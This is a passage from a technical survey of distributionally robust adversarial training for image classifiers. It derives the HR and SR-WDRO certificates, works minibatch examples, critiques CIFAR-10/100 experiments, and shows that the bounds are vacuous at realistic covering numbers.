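$$L^{\mathrm{HR}}_{\varepsilon,\alpha,r}(\theta)=\max_{p,q,s}\ \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\ell_i+q_0B,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are probability vectors with entries numbered from 0 to $n$, and

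$$p_i+s_i=\frac1n,\qquad s_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n s_i\le\alpha,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^n p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\le r.$$

Here $s_i$ is the weight that the adversary moves from example $i$ to an outcome with loss $B$, which gives the weights $p$. The KL shift then turns $p$ into $q$. In the worst case, the adversary moves weight from the examples with the lowest losses.

Robust statistics normally responds to poisoning by trying to find corrupted examples and reduce their influence, whereas HR training discards the examples that the model handles best. Bennouna and Van Parys explain that identifying outliers requires assumptions about the clean data, such as a normal distribution, and they make none. If a share $\alpha$ of the sample may be fake, the missing originals could have had any loss. Under HR training, a mislabelled image with a high loss therefore stays in the training set, and the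 KL shift gives it extra weight.

### The HR certificate and its proof

To get a guarantee, one has to train with limits slightly larger than the corruption one expects. Suppose the test attacker's budget is $\varepsilon$ and poisoning affects at most a share $\alpha$ of the training examples. Let $m(\delta)$ be the covering number of the data space, which is the smallest number of balls of radius $\delta$ that cover all possible examples. For every $\delta>0$ and every sample size, Bennouna and colleagues prove that

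$$\Pr\Big[L_\varepsilon(\theta;P)\le L^{\mathrm{HR}}_{\varepsilon+\delta,\;\alpha+\delta,\;r}(\theta)\ \text{ for all }\theta\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m(\delta)}e^{-rn}.$$

A shorter version of the bound has $1-e^{-rn+O(1)}$ on the right-hand side. The $O(1)$ stands for $m(\delta)\log(4/\delta)$, which does not grow with $n$ but can be enormous. The number of network parameters does not appear in the bound.

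The proof extends the argument behind the smoothed KL ball of Liu, Van Parys and Lam:

1. Inflate the KL ball. Call a clean sample bad if no distribution within Lévy–Prokhorov distance $\delta$ of it has a KL divergence of at most $r$ to $P$.
2. Cover the set of all bad empirical distributions with balls of radius $\delta$, each centred on a bad distribution. At most $(4/\delta)^{m(\delta)}$ balls are enough.
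3. Apply a large-deviation bound, a relative of Sanov's theorem, to each ball. The probability that the sample lands in a ball is at most $e^{-n\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest KL divergence to $P$ inside it. Every distribution in the ball is within $\delta$ of a bad one, so $\kappa$ is at least $r$. Adding up over the balls limits the probability of a bad sample to $(4/\delta)^{m(\delta)}e^{-rn}$.
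4. If the sample is not bad, some $P'$ close to it satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(P',P)\le r$. Attack $P$ and $P'$ with the same perturbations. Applying one function to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so it is still at most $r$. The attacked version of $P'$ lies within $\varepsilon+\delta$ of the observed sample, apart from a share $\alpha+\delta$ of its mass. The attacked population is therefore in the enlarged HR set.

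Bennouna and colleagues use duality to prove a stronger result for the last step. When $\alpha=0$, the worst-case loss is exactly the same whether the attack comes before or after the KL shift.

The theorem requires a poisoning limit of at least $\delta$ even when nobody has poisoned the data. But the robust-overfitting experiments in the same paper use HR training with a poisoning limit of zero, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them. For clean data a simpler argument fills this hole. Divide the data space into $k$ cells, each at most $\sigma$ across, and spread the weight of each training example over its own cell in proportion to $P$. No weight moves further than $\sigma$. The divergence of the result from $P$ depends only on the share of the sample in each cell, so Sanov's theorem for $k$ outcomes applies, and step 4 works as before. This gives

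$$\Pr\Big[L_\varepsilon(\theta;P)\le L^{\mathrm{HR}}_{\varepsilon+\sigma,\,0,\,r}(\theta)\ \text{ for all }\theta\Big]\ \ge\ 1-(n+1)^ke^{-rn}.$$

This removes the poisoning limit, but the main difficulty remains because the number of cells depends on dimension in the same way as a covering number.

### What the certificate gives in one dimension

Take the earlier threshold classifier, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1 and a budget of 0.1. If $\delta=0.05$, 20 balls cover the data space, and 10,000 clean training examples give 95% confidence at

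$$r=\frac{20\log80+\log20}{10{,}000}\approx0.0091.$$

The certificate for the correct threshold then builds up as follows:

| Allowance | Error rate |
|---|---|
| True adversarial error at budget 0.1 | 10% |
| Training adversarial error at budget 0.15 | about 15% |
| Moving a further 5% of the weight to errors | about 20% |
| KL shift with $r=0.0091$ | about 26% |

The guarantee is valid and informative, but it is more than twice the true error. Most of the excess comes from $\delta$, not from the KL shift. A smaller $\delta$ reduces the first two allowances but requires more balls and therefore a larger $r$.

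### HR tightness

Bennouna and colleagues also prove that no other rule can give a lower value than the HR loss without weakening the guarantee. If a rule gives a lower value for some model on some sample, then there is a population, and an adversary within the limits $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$, for which the rule's failure probability falls more slowly than $e^{-rn}$. The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and continuous in the data, and that $\alpha$ and $r$ are positive.

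The proof resembles the one for the plain KL ball, with a poisoner added. The population before the test-time attack is the worst distribution for that sample at a slightly smaller radius. Clean samples from this population have the proportions the poisoner needs more often than the rate $e^{-rn}$ allows. The poisoner changes these samples to match the proportions of the original one, so the rule underestimates the test loss. Unlike the optimality theorem for the plain KL ball, this argument does not require the competing rule to be continuous.

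Like that theorem, it concerns a fixed $r$ as the sample grows, and it protects against the worst-case population. It does not imply that the HR loss is close to the truth for a particular population, as the 26% certificate shows. It also does not imply that the factor $(4/\delta)^{m(\delta)}$ is necessary.

### SR-WDRO: a budget for the average movement

Liu and colleagues replaced the limit on individual movements with a Wasserstein distance in 2025. Let $W_p(A,B)$ be the $p$-th root of the least average of (distance moved)$^p$, so that $p=1$ gives the ordinary Wasserstein distance. The SR-WDRO set and loss are

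$$\mathcal U^{\mathrm{SR}}_{\varepsilon,r}=\{Q:\ W_p(P_n,P')\le\varepsilon,\ \mathrm{KL}(P',Q)\le r\ \text{for some }P'\},\qquad L^{\mathrm{SR}}_{\varepsilon,r}(\theta)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal U^{\mathrm{SR}}_{\varepsilon,r}}L(\theta;Q).$$

If every example moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the average movement is also at most $\varepsilon$. The SR-WDRO set therefore contains the HR set with $\alpha=0$ and the same $\varepsilon$ and $r$, so the SR-WDRO loss is at least as high as the HR loss.

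Liu and colleagues prove two certificates. One is for ordinary test loss and uses the whole budget as slack. With $D$ the diameter of the data space and $\delta=\big(\varepsilon/(D+1)\big)^p$,

$$\Pr\big[L(\theta;P)\le L^{\mathrm{SR}}_{\varepsilon,r}(\theta)\ \text{ for all }\theta\big]\ \ge\ 1-\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m(\delta)}e^{-rn}.$$

The other is for test adversarial loss and needs an additional budget $\sigma$. With $\delta=\big(\sigma/(D+1)\big)^p$,

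$$\Pr\big[L_\varepsilon(\theta;P)\le L^{\mathrm{SR}}_{\varepsilon+\sigma,r}(\theta)\ \text{ for all }\theta\big]\ \ge\ 1-\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m(\delta)}e^{-rn}.$$

The first three steps of the HR proof carry over. The diameter $D$ appears because a Lévy–Prokhorov distance of $\delta$ allows a fraction $\delta$ of the mass to move across the entire data space, which can raise $W_p$ to $(D+1)\delta^{1/p}$.

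This is a problem in classification, where Liu and colleagues stop the adversary from changing labels by adding a very large constant $M$ to the distance between examples with different labels. $M$ counts towards $D$. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, distance is the largest change to any pixel, and $p=1$. An additional budget of $2/255$ gives $\delta=1/255$ if $D=1$. With $M=1{,}000$, $\delta$ falls to about $1/128{,}000$, which raises the covering number. The cell argument avoids this problem as well, because it moves no weight further than $\sigma$ and can keep different labels in different cells.

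A training loss based on an average budget can also be far too high when the attacker has a separate budget for each input. In the threshold problem, suppose the sample is large enough that $r$, $\sigma$, $\delta$ and $\alpha$ can all be close to zero. The HR error rate for the correct threshold then approaches the true 10%. With $p=1$, the SR-WDRO error rate approaches 45%, because an adversary with an average budget of 0.1 can leave most inputs alone and push everything within 0.45 of the threshold across it. Error rates are an extreme case because the loss jumps when an input crosses the threshold. For a loss that rises in proportion to the distance moved, the two kinds of budget have the same effect.

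Liu and colleagues also treat training as a zero-sum game between a learner who picks $\theta$ and an adversary who picks $Q$. If the learner moves first, an optimal pair of choices (a Stackelberg equilibrium) exists whenever the parameter set is compact and the loss satisfies mild continuity and growth conditions. This guarantees that some model attains the lowest SR-WDRO loss, but not that training will find it. A Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone, also requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks.

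### One minibatch, step by step

Networks train on small batches of examples. For clean data, with $\alpha=0$, an HR update has three steps:

1. Run PGD on each example in the batch and record the adversarial losses $\ell_i$.
2. Find the weights $w_i$ that maximise $\sum_iw_i\ell_i$, subject to a KL divergence of at most $r$ from equal weights to $w$.
3. Hold the perturbations and weights fixed, and adjust the network to lower $\sum_iw_i\ell_i$.

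Suppose a batch of four has adversarial losses 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3, and $r=0.1$. The best weights are proportional to $1/(\tau-\ell_i)$, and $\tau\approx4.51$ makes the divergence equal to 0.1:

| Adversarial loss | $1/(\tau-\ell_i)$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.232 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.664 | 0.46 |

The loss rises from the plain average of 1.18 to 1.71. The hardest example's gradient has a weight of 46% in the update instead of 25%.

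A poisoning limit of $\alpha=0.25$ would first replace the example with loss 0.2 by one with the largest possible loss. If the largest possible loss is 3, the losses become 0.5, 1, 3 and 3. Their average is 1.88, and the KL shift raises it to 2.36.

HR training adds little computation to adversarial training because the weight problem has one term for each example in the batch, regardless of the size of the network or the images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Bennouna and colleagues report 2.75 minutes per epoch for HR training and 2.60 for adversarial training.

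The loss that HR training reports is not the certified quantity, for three reasons:

- PGD may miss the worst perturbation.
- The algorithm uses the highest loss in the batch in place of $B$, the highest possible loss. In the four-loss example, if an unseen input could have a loss of 10, the worst case would give it 8.7% of the weight, and the HR loss would be 2.08 instead of 1.71.
- For a fixed network, the average of the batch losses is at most the HR loss of the full sample, because each batch has less variation to exploit. In batches of one there would be nothing to reweight, and the average would go back to 1.18.

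All three make the reported HR loss too low, so it can fail as an upper bound on the test adversarial loss. It may still exceed that loss, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

SR-WDRO replaces the attack's hard limit on moving an input with a penalty weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty per unit of distance changes once the input has moved more than $\varepsilon$. After each ordinary step towards higher loss, the algorithm pulls the input back in proportion to $\lambda$. It then lowers $\lambda$ if the average unweighted penalty in the batch was below $\varepsilon$ and raises it if the average was above. The weighting and the network update are the same as in HR training.

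With separate budgets, attacking first and weighting afterwards gives the exact maximum, because raising one example's loss never lowers the weighted total or leaves less budget for the others. With a shared budget, this procedure only approximates the maximum. Suppose the attacker has enough budget to raise one of two losses by 1. The plain average is the same either way, but raising the higher loss increases the reweighted total more. In the exact dual formula that Liu and colleagues derive, the attacker therefore maximises $-\beta\log(\tau-\ell)$, for a constant $\beta$, minus a penalty for moving the example. The logarithmic term is steepest at high losses. Their algorithm instead maximises the plain loss minus the penalty.

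### Reweighting before moving

The optimal-transport-regularised divergences that Birrell and Shen analyse put the two stages in the opposite order. In the KL case, the divergence of $Q$ from the sample is

$$\inf_{P'}\big\{\mathrm{KL}(P',P_n)+C(P',Q)\big\},$$

where $C$ is the least average cost of moving $P'$ to $Q$. The adversary first changes the weights of the training examples and then moves them. A single radius $r$ limits the sum, so an adversary who spends more on movement has less left for reweighting. The worst-case loss is

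$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_{\lambda,i}/\lambda}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\ell_{\lambda,i}$ is the highest loss the adversary can reach from example $i$, after subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost of getting there.

With the usual hard budget, $\ell_{\lambda,i}$ is the adversarial loss, and the weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$. For the four losses above and $r=0.1$, the weights are 0.16, 0.18, 0.21 and 0.45, and the loss is 1.69, almost the same as with HR training.

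The reversed KL ball only reweights the sample, so under a hard budget all of $Q$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of some training example. By contrast, the HR set at $r=0.1$ lets up to 9.5% of the mass lie anywhere, even with $\alpha=0$. A kind of input missing from the sample can therefore raise the exact HR loss, but the training algorithm uses the batch maximum, which largely removes this advantage.

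In the poisoning setting, the order of the KL shift and the movement reflects when the adversary acts. Bennouna and Van Parys use the HR order for an adversary who corrupts the sample after seeing it. For an adversary who has to corrupt the data source before sampling, they apply the KL shift first and the movement second, but keep the KL direction of the HR set.

### A divergence inside each perturbation ball

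Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, use a divergence for a different purpose. They want to avoid the intractable search for the single worst perturbation, so they let the attacker choose a random one and penalise choices that are far from uniform over the perturbation ball. With a KL penalty of strength $\eta$, the loss on example $z$ becomes

$$\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{\ell(\theta;z')/\eta}\big],$$

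where $z'$ is uniform over the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $z$. This is a smooth function that never exceeds the adversarial loss and approaches it as $\eta$ tends to zero. For a loss with slope 1 in one dimension and a budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation raises the loss by 0.1, while the smooth version rises by 0.070 at $\eta=0.01$ and by 0.095 at $\eta=0.001$. Wang and colleagues warn that a small $\eta$ can cause numerical errors.

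The method keeps every training example's weight at $1/n$, so it doesn't correct for a sample whose proportions differ from the population's. It addresses the part of the reported gap that comes from failing to find the worst perturbation, a search for which HR training and SR-WDRO use PGD.

### How the guarantees differ

The HR and SR-WDRO theorems give an upper bound on test adversarial loss that holds for every model at once. The price depends on the covering number of the data space. Birrell and Shen instead bound the difference between $V$ and $V_n$, the lowest worst-case losses around $P$ and $P_n$. For classification with losses between 0 and $b$, they prove that

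$$\Pr\big[V-V_n\ge\max\{R_n,\tilde R_n\}+t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2/b^2}+e^{-2nt^2/(bc)^2}+\sum_y e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2},$$

and the same for $V_n-V$. Here $R_n$ and $\tilde R_n$ measure the complexity of the models, $c$ depends on the divergence, and $p_y$ is the probability of class $y$. The final sum covers the chance that some class makes up less than a share $p_0$ of the sample. With ten equally common classes, 50,000 examples and $p_0=0.09$, it is only about 0.0005.

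Birrell and Shen consider this kind of result more meaningful for adversarial training than a high-probability upper bound, such as the one Liu, Van Parys and Lam proved. Their objection is reasonable, since a rule that always returned the largest possible loss would also give a valid upper bound. HR tightness partly addresses it, because no smaller upper bound has the same guarantee. And someone who wants to know how badly a trained model could perform under attack needs an upper bound on $L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P)$. Birrell and Shen's $V$ allows the adversary to reweight the population as well as move its examples, so at a fixed radius $V_n$ does not converge to the lowest test adversarial loss. The HR and SR-WDRO losses also stay above the test adversarial loss if $r$ is fixed.

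Wang and colleagues' guarantee is also an upper bound, up to a small error, but on the population version of their smoothed problem. The bound depends on the class of models, and they work out the details for linear models and neural networks. Because the smoothed loss is at most the adversarial loss, certifying test adversarial loss would still require adding the difference between the two. In the one-dimensional example at $\eta=0.01$, that difference is 0.03, nearly a third of the damage that the worst perturbation causes.

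## Do these training methods close the gap in experiments?

Experiments on HR training and SR-WDRO mostly measure robust overfitting rather than the adversarial generalisation gap. They track how far robust test accuracy falls between the best checkpoint and the end of training, and rarely include robust accuracy on the training images. A method can reduce that fall by raising the final accuracy or by lowering the best accuracy.

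### SR-WDRO on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on each dataset, with a budget of 8/255, ten-step PGD attacks and $r=0.1$. They also trained a larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. They compared SR-WDRO with plain adversarial training, HR training and UDR-AT, a form of Wasserstein DRO that uses the same soft-budget attack as SR-WDRO but weights all examples equally. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD.

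| Dataset and network | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 84.8% | 45.2% | 52.9% |
| | HR | 84.0% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| | UDR-AT | 83.9% | 46.6% | 53.2% |
| | SR-WDRO | 83.3% | 48.6% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 57.4% | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| | HR | 56.7% | 21.2% | 28.4% |
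| | UDR-AT | 56.2% | 22.1% | 29.4% |
| | SR-WDRO | 56.7% | 23.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Plain adversarial training | 86.5% | 48.8% | 55.6% |
| | HR | 84.9% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| | UDR-AT | 86.0% | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| | SR-WDRO | 84.5% | 51.3% | 53.9% |

SR-WDRO had the highest final accuracy in all three comparisons, and the differences are larger than the variation between seeds. But plain adversarial training's best checkpoint beat SR-WDRO's best checkpoint every time. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, it was 4.3 points more robust than the final SR-WDRO network and 1.0 point more robust than the best SR-WDRO checkpoint. Liu and colleagues picked the best checkpoints by their test accuracy, which slightly inflates their scores. The bias is probably small, since Rice and colleagues lost only 0.2 points by choosing on 1,000 held-out images instead.

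SR-WDRO's lead over plain adversarial training at the end of training grows with the budget, from 2.2 points at 6/255 to 5.3 points at 12/255. At 12/255, its best checkpoint was also slightly ahead, at 42.2% against 41.8%. The soft-budget attack seems to explain this improvement, because UDR-AT reached 42.7% without a KL ball.

HR training looks less effective under AutoAttack than under PGD. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 AutoAttack scores were 41.6% for plain adversarial training, 42.0% for HR, 42.8% for UDR-AT and 44.1% for SR-WDRO. These are probably scores for the final networks, since plain adversarial training had only 42.9% accuracy in the same test under 200 steps of PGD. HR's lead over plain adversarial training was 2.2 points under ten-step PGD and 2.4 points under 200 steps, but only 0.4 points under AutoAttack, where SR-WDRO kept a lead of 2.4 points. Most of HR's apparent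 gain is therefore resistance to PGD in particular, at both attack lengths.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A larger KL radius reduces overfitting further but lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Liu and colleagues found that this accuracy fell from 84.8% at $r=0$ to 80.4% at $r=0.2$, and they chose $r=0.1$ as a compromise.

Training against a stronger attacker than the one expected at test time also trades ordinary accuracy for robustness, without requiring a KL ball. The next table compares the two approaches, with all networks tested at 8/255.

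| Method and training budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, 8/255 | 84.8% | 41.6% |
| Plain adversarial training, 10/255 | 82.3% | 43.2% |
| Plain adversarial training, 12/255 | 79.6% | 44.5% |
| SR-WDRO, 8/255 | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| SR-WDRO, 12/255 | 76.3% | 46.9% |

At the end of training, plain adversarial training at 12/255 is about as robust as SR-WDRO at 8/255, but its ordinary accuracy is 3.8 points lower, so SR-WDRO has the better tradeoff. TRADES is a stronger competitor. It finished with 82.7% ordinary accuracy and 51.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with SR-WDRO's 48.6% under the same attack.

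### What the KL ball adds

SR-WDRO differs from UDR-AT only in its KL weights, and HR training differs from plain adversarial training in the same way when its poisoning limit is zero. Subtracting within each pair isolates the effect of the weights:

| Comparison | Change in final robust accuracy (points) | Change in best robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HR minus plain, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +2.2 | −1.7 |
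| HR minus plain, CIFAR-100 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| HR minus plain, CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| SR-WDRO minus UDR-AT, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| SR-WDRO minus UDR-AT, CIFAR-100 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| SR-WDRO minus UDR-AT, CIFAR-10, WideResNet | +2.3 | −2.0 |

The weights lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy in all six comparisons and raised the final checkpoint's accuracy in four of them. On the WideResNet, HR training reduced the drop between the best and final checkpoints from 6.8 points to 4.0, but only because the best checkpoint was worse. The final checkpoint did not improve.

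### The earlier results for HR training

In 2023, Bennouna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Rice and colleagues with a similar ResNet-18 and added HR training. Their robust test errors, given without any measure of variation between runs, were:

| Method | Final robust test error | Best robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 53.9% | 46.8% |
| TRADES | 52.0% | 48.8% |
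| HR | 49.6% | 47.8% |
| Plain adversarial training with early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |

HR training reduced final error by 4.3 points in the original experiments, about twice the reduction Liu and colleagues found when they reran it. Their rerun is a useful independent check, but HR competed with their own method, and they may have tuned it less carefully. Both groups found that HR made the best checkpoint worse.

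Bennouna and colleagues argue that HR training makes early stopping unnecessary because test loss falls throughout training. However, test error still rose to 1.8 points above its best value, so HR training appears to be better at limiting the network's confidence in its mistakes than at preventing them.

They acknowledge that the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training beats the final HR network, but argue that this checkpoint may be hard to find in practice, because test performance changes steeply around it and a small dataset leaves few images for validation. This concern is reasonable for small datasets, but on CIFAR-10, early stopping on held-out images gave an error 2.7 points below that of the final HR network.

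Neither method adds enough computation to be a serious drawback. Bennouna and colleagues report that HR training added 3% to the time per epoch for an EfficientNet on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On MNIST, an epoch took more than four times as long because the network is so small that solving for the weights takes most of the time. Liu and colleagues measured 63 seconds per CIFAR-10 epoch for plain adversarial training, 69 for HR and 71 for SR-WDRO. Early stopping can save much more time than those extra seconds add, since the best checkpoint usually comes about halfway through the run.

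### Training on part of the data

If the KL ball corrects for statistical error, it should help most when the sample is small. Bennouna and colleagues trained networks on 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of CIFAR-10 with $r$ set to 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25, and repeated each setting on ten random subsamples. A positive $r$ lowered the test loss, especially with little data, and larger values of $r$ made the loss vary less between subsamples.

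But this study set the perturbation budget to zero, so it concerns ordinary loss. A separate comparison included an attack, with a Euclidean budget of 0.1, and chose the settings of each method on validation data:

| Training data | Robust test error, plain adversarial training | Robust test error, HR |
|---|---|---|
| All of CIFAR-10 | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| A quarter | 33.8% | 33.0% |
| A quarter, with 10% of labels flipped | 40.6% | 36.6% |

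With clean labels, HR's lead was smaller on a quarter of the data than on all of it, whereas a correction for statistical error should help more when there is less data. The two leads differ by less than a point, so this is weak evidence either way. HR's largest lead came with flipped labels, which its poisoning limit $\alpha$ is designed to handle. HR also had more chances to find good settings, because Bennouna and colleagues tried 64 combinations of its three parameters but only four budgets for plain adversarial training.

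Another result suggests that the KL ball did not always contribute. With a quarter of the data, flipped labels and no attack at test time, HR had a mean error of 25.3% and a worst error of 27.1% over ten trials. A version with only the poisoning limit had the same mean and worst errors. Validation probably chose $r=0$ for HR in this setting, even though the sample was small.

### Does the HR training loss exceed the test loss?

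Bennouna and colleagues also report that the HR training loss was, with high probability, an upper bound on the adversarial test loss, while the other methods' training losses were not. This would mean that the certificate holds in practice. In their main comparison, they used a quarter of the data, flipped 10% of the training labels and attacked test images with a Euclidean budget of 0.1. This attack was much weaker than the usual one, which can change every pixel value by 8/255, a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74. For the experiment at 8/255, they plot only test results.

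Flipping training labels makes the claim easier to satisfy, because the test labels remain correct. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.7 on every attacked image and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. Its test loss is 0.36. On the training set, the flipped examples each have a loss of 3.40, which raises the average to 0.66. The training loss is almost twice the test loss, even with no allowance for statistical error. The other methods' training losses still fell below their test losses, probably because those networks memorised many of the wrong labels. HR training evidently limited this memorisation better, which is an advantage, but a different one from covering finite-sample error.

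The poisoning limit also raises the reported training loss directly. In separate experiments with $r=0$ and no attack, Bennouna and colleagues found that the training loss exceeded the test loss whenever $\alpha$ was roughly as large as the share of flipped labels. The KL ball may therefore contribute little or nothing to the upper bound in the combined setting. Testing its contribution would require clean labels, $\alpha=0$ and an attack of the usual strength.

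Ten trials are also too few to show that the bound holds with high probability. Even if it held in all ten, a procedure that fails 26% of the time would still succeed ten times in a row with probability $0.74^{10}$, or about 5%. Showing a success rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row. The trials also used overlapping data, since two random quarters of the same dataset share a quarter of their images on average.

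### Results for optimal-transport-regularised divergences

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, tested the ambiguity sets that reweight examples before moving them. Their method, ARMOR, can be added to existing training losses. They combined it with UDR, TRADES and MART, a loss that puts more emphasis on misclassified examples. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies under AutoAttack were:

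| Training loss | Hard budget, equal weights | Soft budget, equal weights | With ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 42.5% | 48.4% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 49.9% | 51.8% |
| MART | 48.2% | 49.1% | 50.6% |

ARMOR kept the soft budget in the first row and the hard budget in the other two. Reweighting alone therefore added 0.2 points to UDR, 2.7 to TRADES and 2.4 to MART. Birrell and Shen cite these experiments as evidence that reweighting improves adversarial training.

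The evidence is not strong. Birrell and Ebrahimi don't report variation between runs, and they copied the figures for every method without ARMOR, except UDR, from an earlier paper. In their table, changing plain adversarial training from a hard to a soft budget adds 5.9 points, while the same change added 1.2 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the copied results may differ from the new ones in more than the method. Birrell and Ebrahimi's best CIFAR-100 score under AutoAttack is 50.2%, well above the 44.78% of the RobustBench leader at 8/255, so their test was probably easier. They also report only one figure per method, which isn't enough to tell whether ARMOR reduces robust overfitting.

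Some of ARMOR's benefit may come from training on unattacked images as well as attacked ones. On MNIST, plain adversarial training had 97.1% accuracy under PGD. One version of ARMOR had 97.3% when it trained on attacked images alone and 98.1% when it also trained on unattacked ones, so adding the unattacked images helped more than the reweighting did.

### Correcting the sample or regularising the network

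KL weights could reduce overfitting without correcting any error in the sample's proportions. They give less weight to examples on which the network already has low loss, so training does less to make it still more confident on them. Yu, Han and colleagues similarly eliminated robust overfitting by leaving out low-loss examples. On this view, the KL ball is a regulariser, which stops a network from fitting its training set too closely.

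The training algorithm fits this view better. It applies the limit $r$ within each small batch, and nothing in the update depends on $n$, so doubling the dataset would reduce statistical error but leave the reweighting just as strong. Liu and colleagues also chose $r$ by its effect on accuracy, not by calculating how far a sample of 50,000 is likely to be from the population.

Methods with no such statistical basis also reduce robust overfitting. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) describes earlier reweighting schemes as helping to some extent, including one that weights examples by their distance from the decision boundary. BETA-AT, a method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives the attacker a different objective from the network's and uses no KL ball. On CIFAR-10, it showed no robust overfitting. It performed about as well as other methods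 under early stopping and much better at the last checkpoint.

The stronger effect on small samples does not show that the statistical explanation is right, because regularisers usually help more when data are scarce. A better test would use a population with known proportions. Researchers could treat several million generated images as $P$, draw 50,000 of them for training, and sort the whole pool into groups of similar images. They could then weight the training examples so that each group had the same share as in $P$. If HR training helped and this weighting did not, the benefit of HR training would have to come from something other than correcting the proportions of those groups. If the weighting helped about as much as HR training, the statistical explanation would gain support.

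### Comparison with newer remedies

Liu and colleagues did not compare SR-WDRO with training on generated images or with adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to withstand small harmful changes to its parameters as well as its inputs. Results from other papers give only a rough idea of how it compares. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) blends a network's current parameters with earlier ones. Its ResNet-18 reached 48.80% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 0.40 points above the best of four older methods, and accuracy differed little between the best and final checkpoints. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45%, averaged over four runs, for a faster method that selects its checkpoint on validation images. In its main comparison, only multi-step adversarial training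 with averaged weights did better, and it required several times as much computation.

Both figures are well above SR-WDRO's 44.1%, but the comparison is unfair to SR-WDRO because its score is probably for the last checkpoint. An AutoAttack score for SR-WDRO's best checkpoint would allow a fairer comparison with the 2026 method. Parameter interpolation is a more direct competitor to SR-WDRO, because it is also meant to keep the last checkpoint robust and doesn't appear to make the best one less robust.

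Generated images have produced larger gains, although Huang and colleagues obtained theirs with larger networks. Adding KL weights to training on generated images would also help explain how the weights work. If the weights correct for finite-sample error, they should have almost no effect on a classifier that trains on tens of millions of images.

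## What do high-probability bounds guarantee on real datasets?

The SR-WDRO theorems state every constant, so we can work out the confidence that they give on CIFAR-10. Take the 50,000 training images and the radius $r=0.1$ that Liu and colleagues used, with $p=1$. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the distance between two images is the largest change to any value. If we leave labels aside for the moment, the diameter $D$ is 1. An extra budget of $\sigma=8/255$ then gives $\delta=4/255$, or about 0.016, and the stated confidence is

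$$1-\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m}e^{-rn}=1-255^{\,m}\,e^{-5000},$$

where $m$ is the covering number of the data space at radius $\delta$. This is positive only if $m$ is at most $5000/\ln255\approx902$. The limit works almost like a switch. With 901 balls the confidence is above 99.9%, and with 903 it is below zero.

### The reply from intrinsic dimension

Liu and colleagues concede that the condition on $m$ may seem strong, because covering numbers grow exponentially with dimension. But they argue that real images occupy only a low-dimensional part of pixel space, citing estimates of its intrinsic dimension of about 13 for MNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. They therefore consider the covering number "not excessively large in practice".

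The reply is right about which dimension matters. The proof only has to cover the clean population, since the attack comes afterwards, so it does no harm if perturbed images leave the thin set. But the numbers are still far too large. A cube with sides of length 1 in $k$ dimensions takes about $(1/2\delta)^k\approx32^k$ balls:

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | Balls of radius 4/255 | Training images for positive confidence at $r=0.1$ |
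|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13 | $4\times10^{19}$ | $2\times10^{21}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | $10^{39}$ | $7\times10^{40}$ |
| ImageNet, upper estimate | 43 | $4\times10^{64}$ | $2\times10^{66}$ |

902 balls are slightly too few to cover two dimensions. Each additional dimension requires about 32 times as much data, so even 50 million images would not be enough to cover four.

The figure of $10^{39}$ is only a rough guide, because a 26-dimensional set can be much smaller than a cube with sides of length 1. A cruder count doesn't use dimension. Two images can share a ball of radius 4/255 only if none of their 3,072 pixel values differs by more than 8/255. Apart from near-duplicates, two photographs nearly always differ by more than that in at least one pixel value. Almost every training image therefore needs its own ball, so $m$ is roughly $n$ or more.

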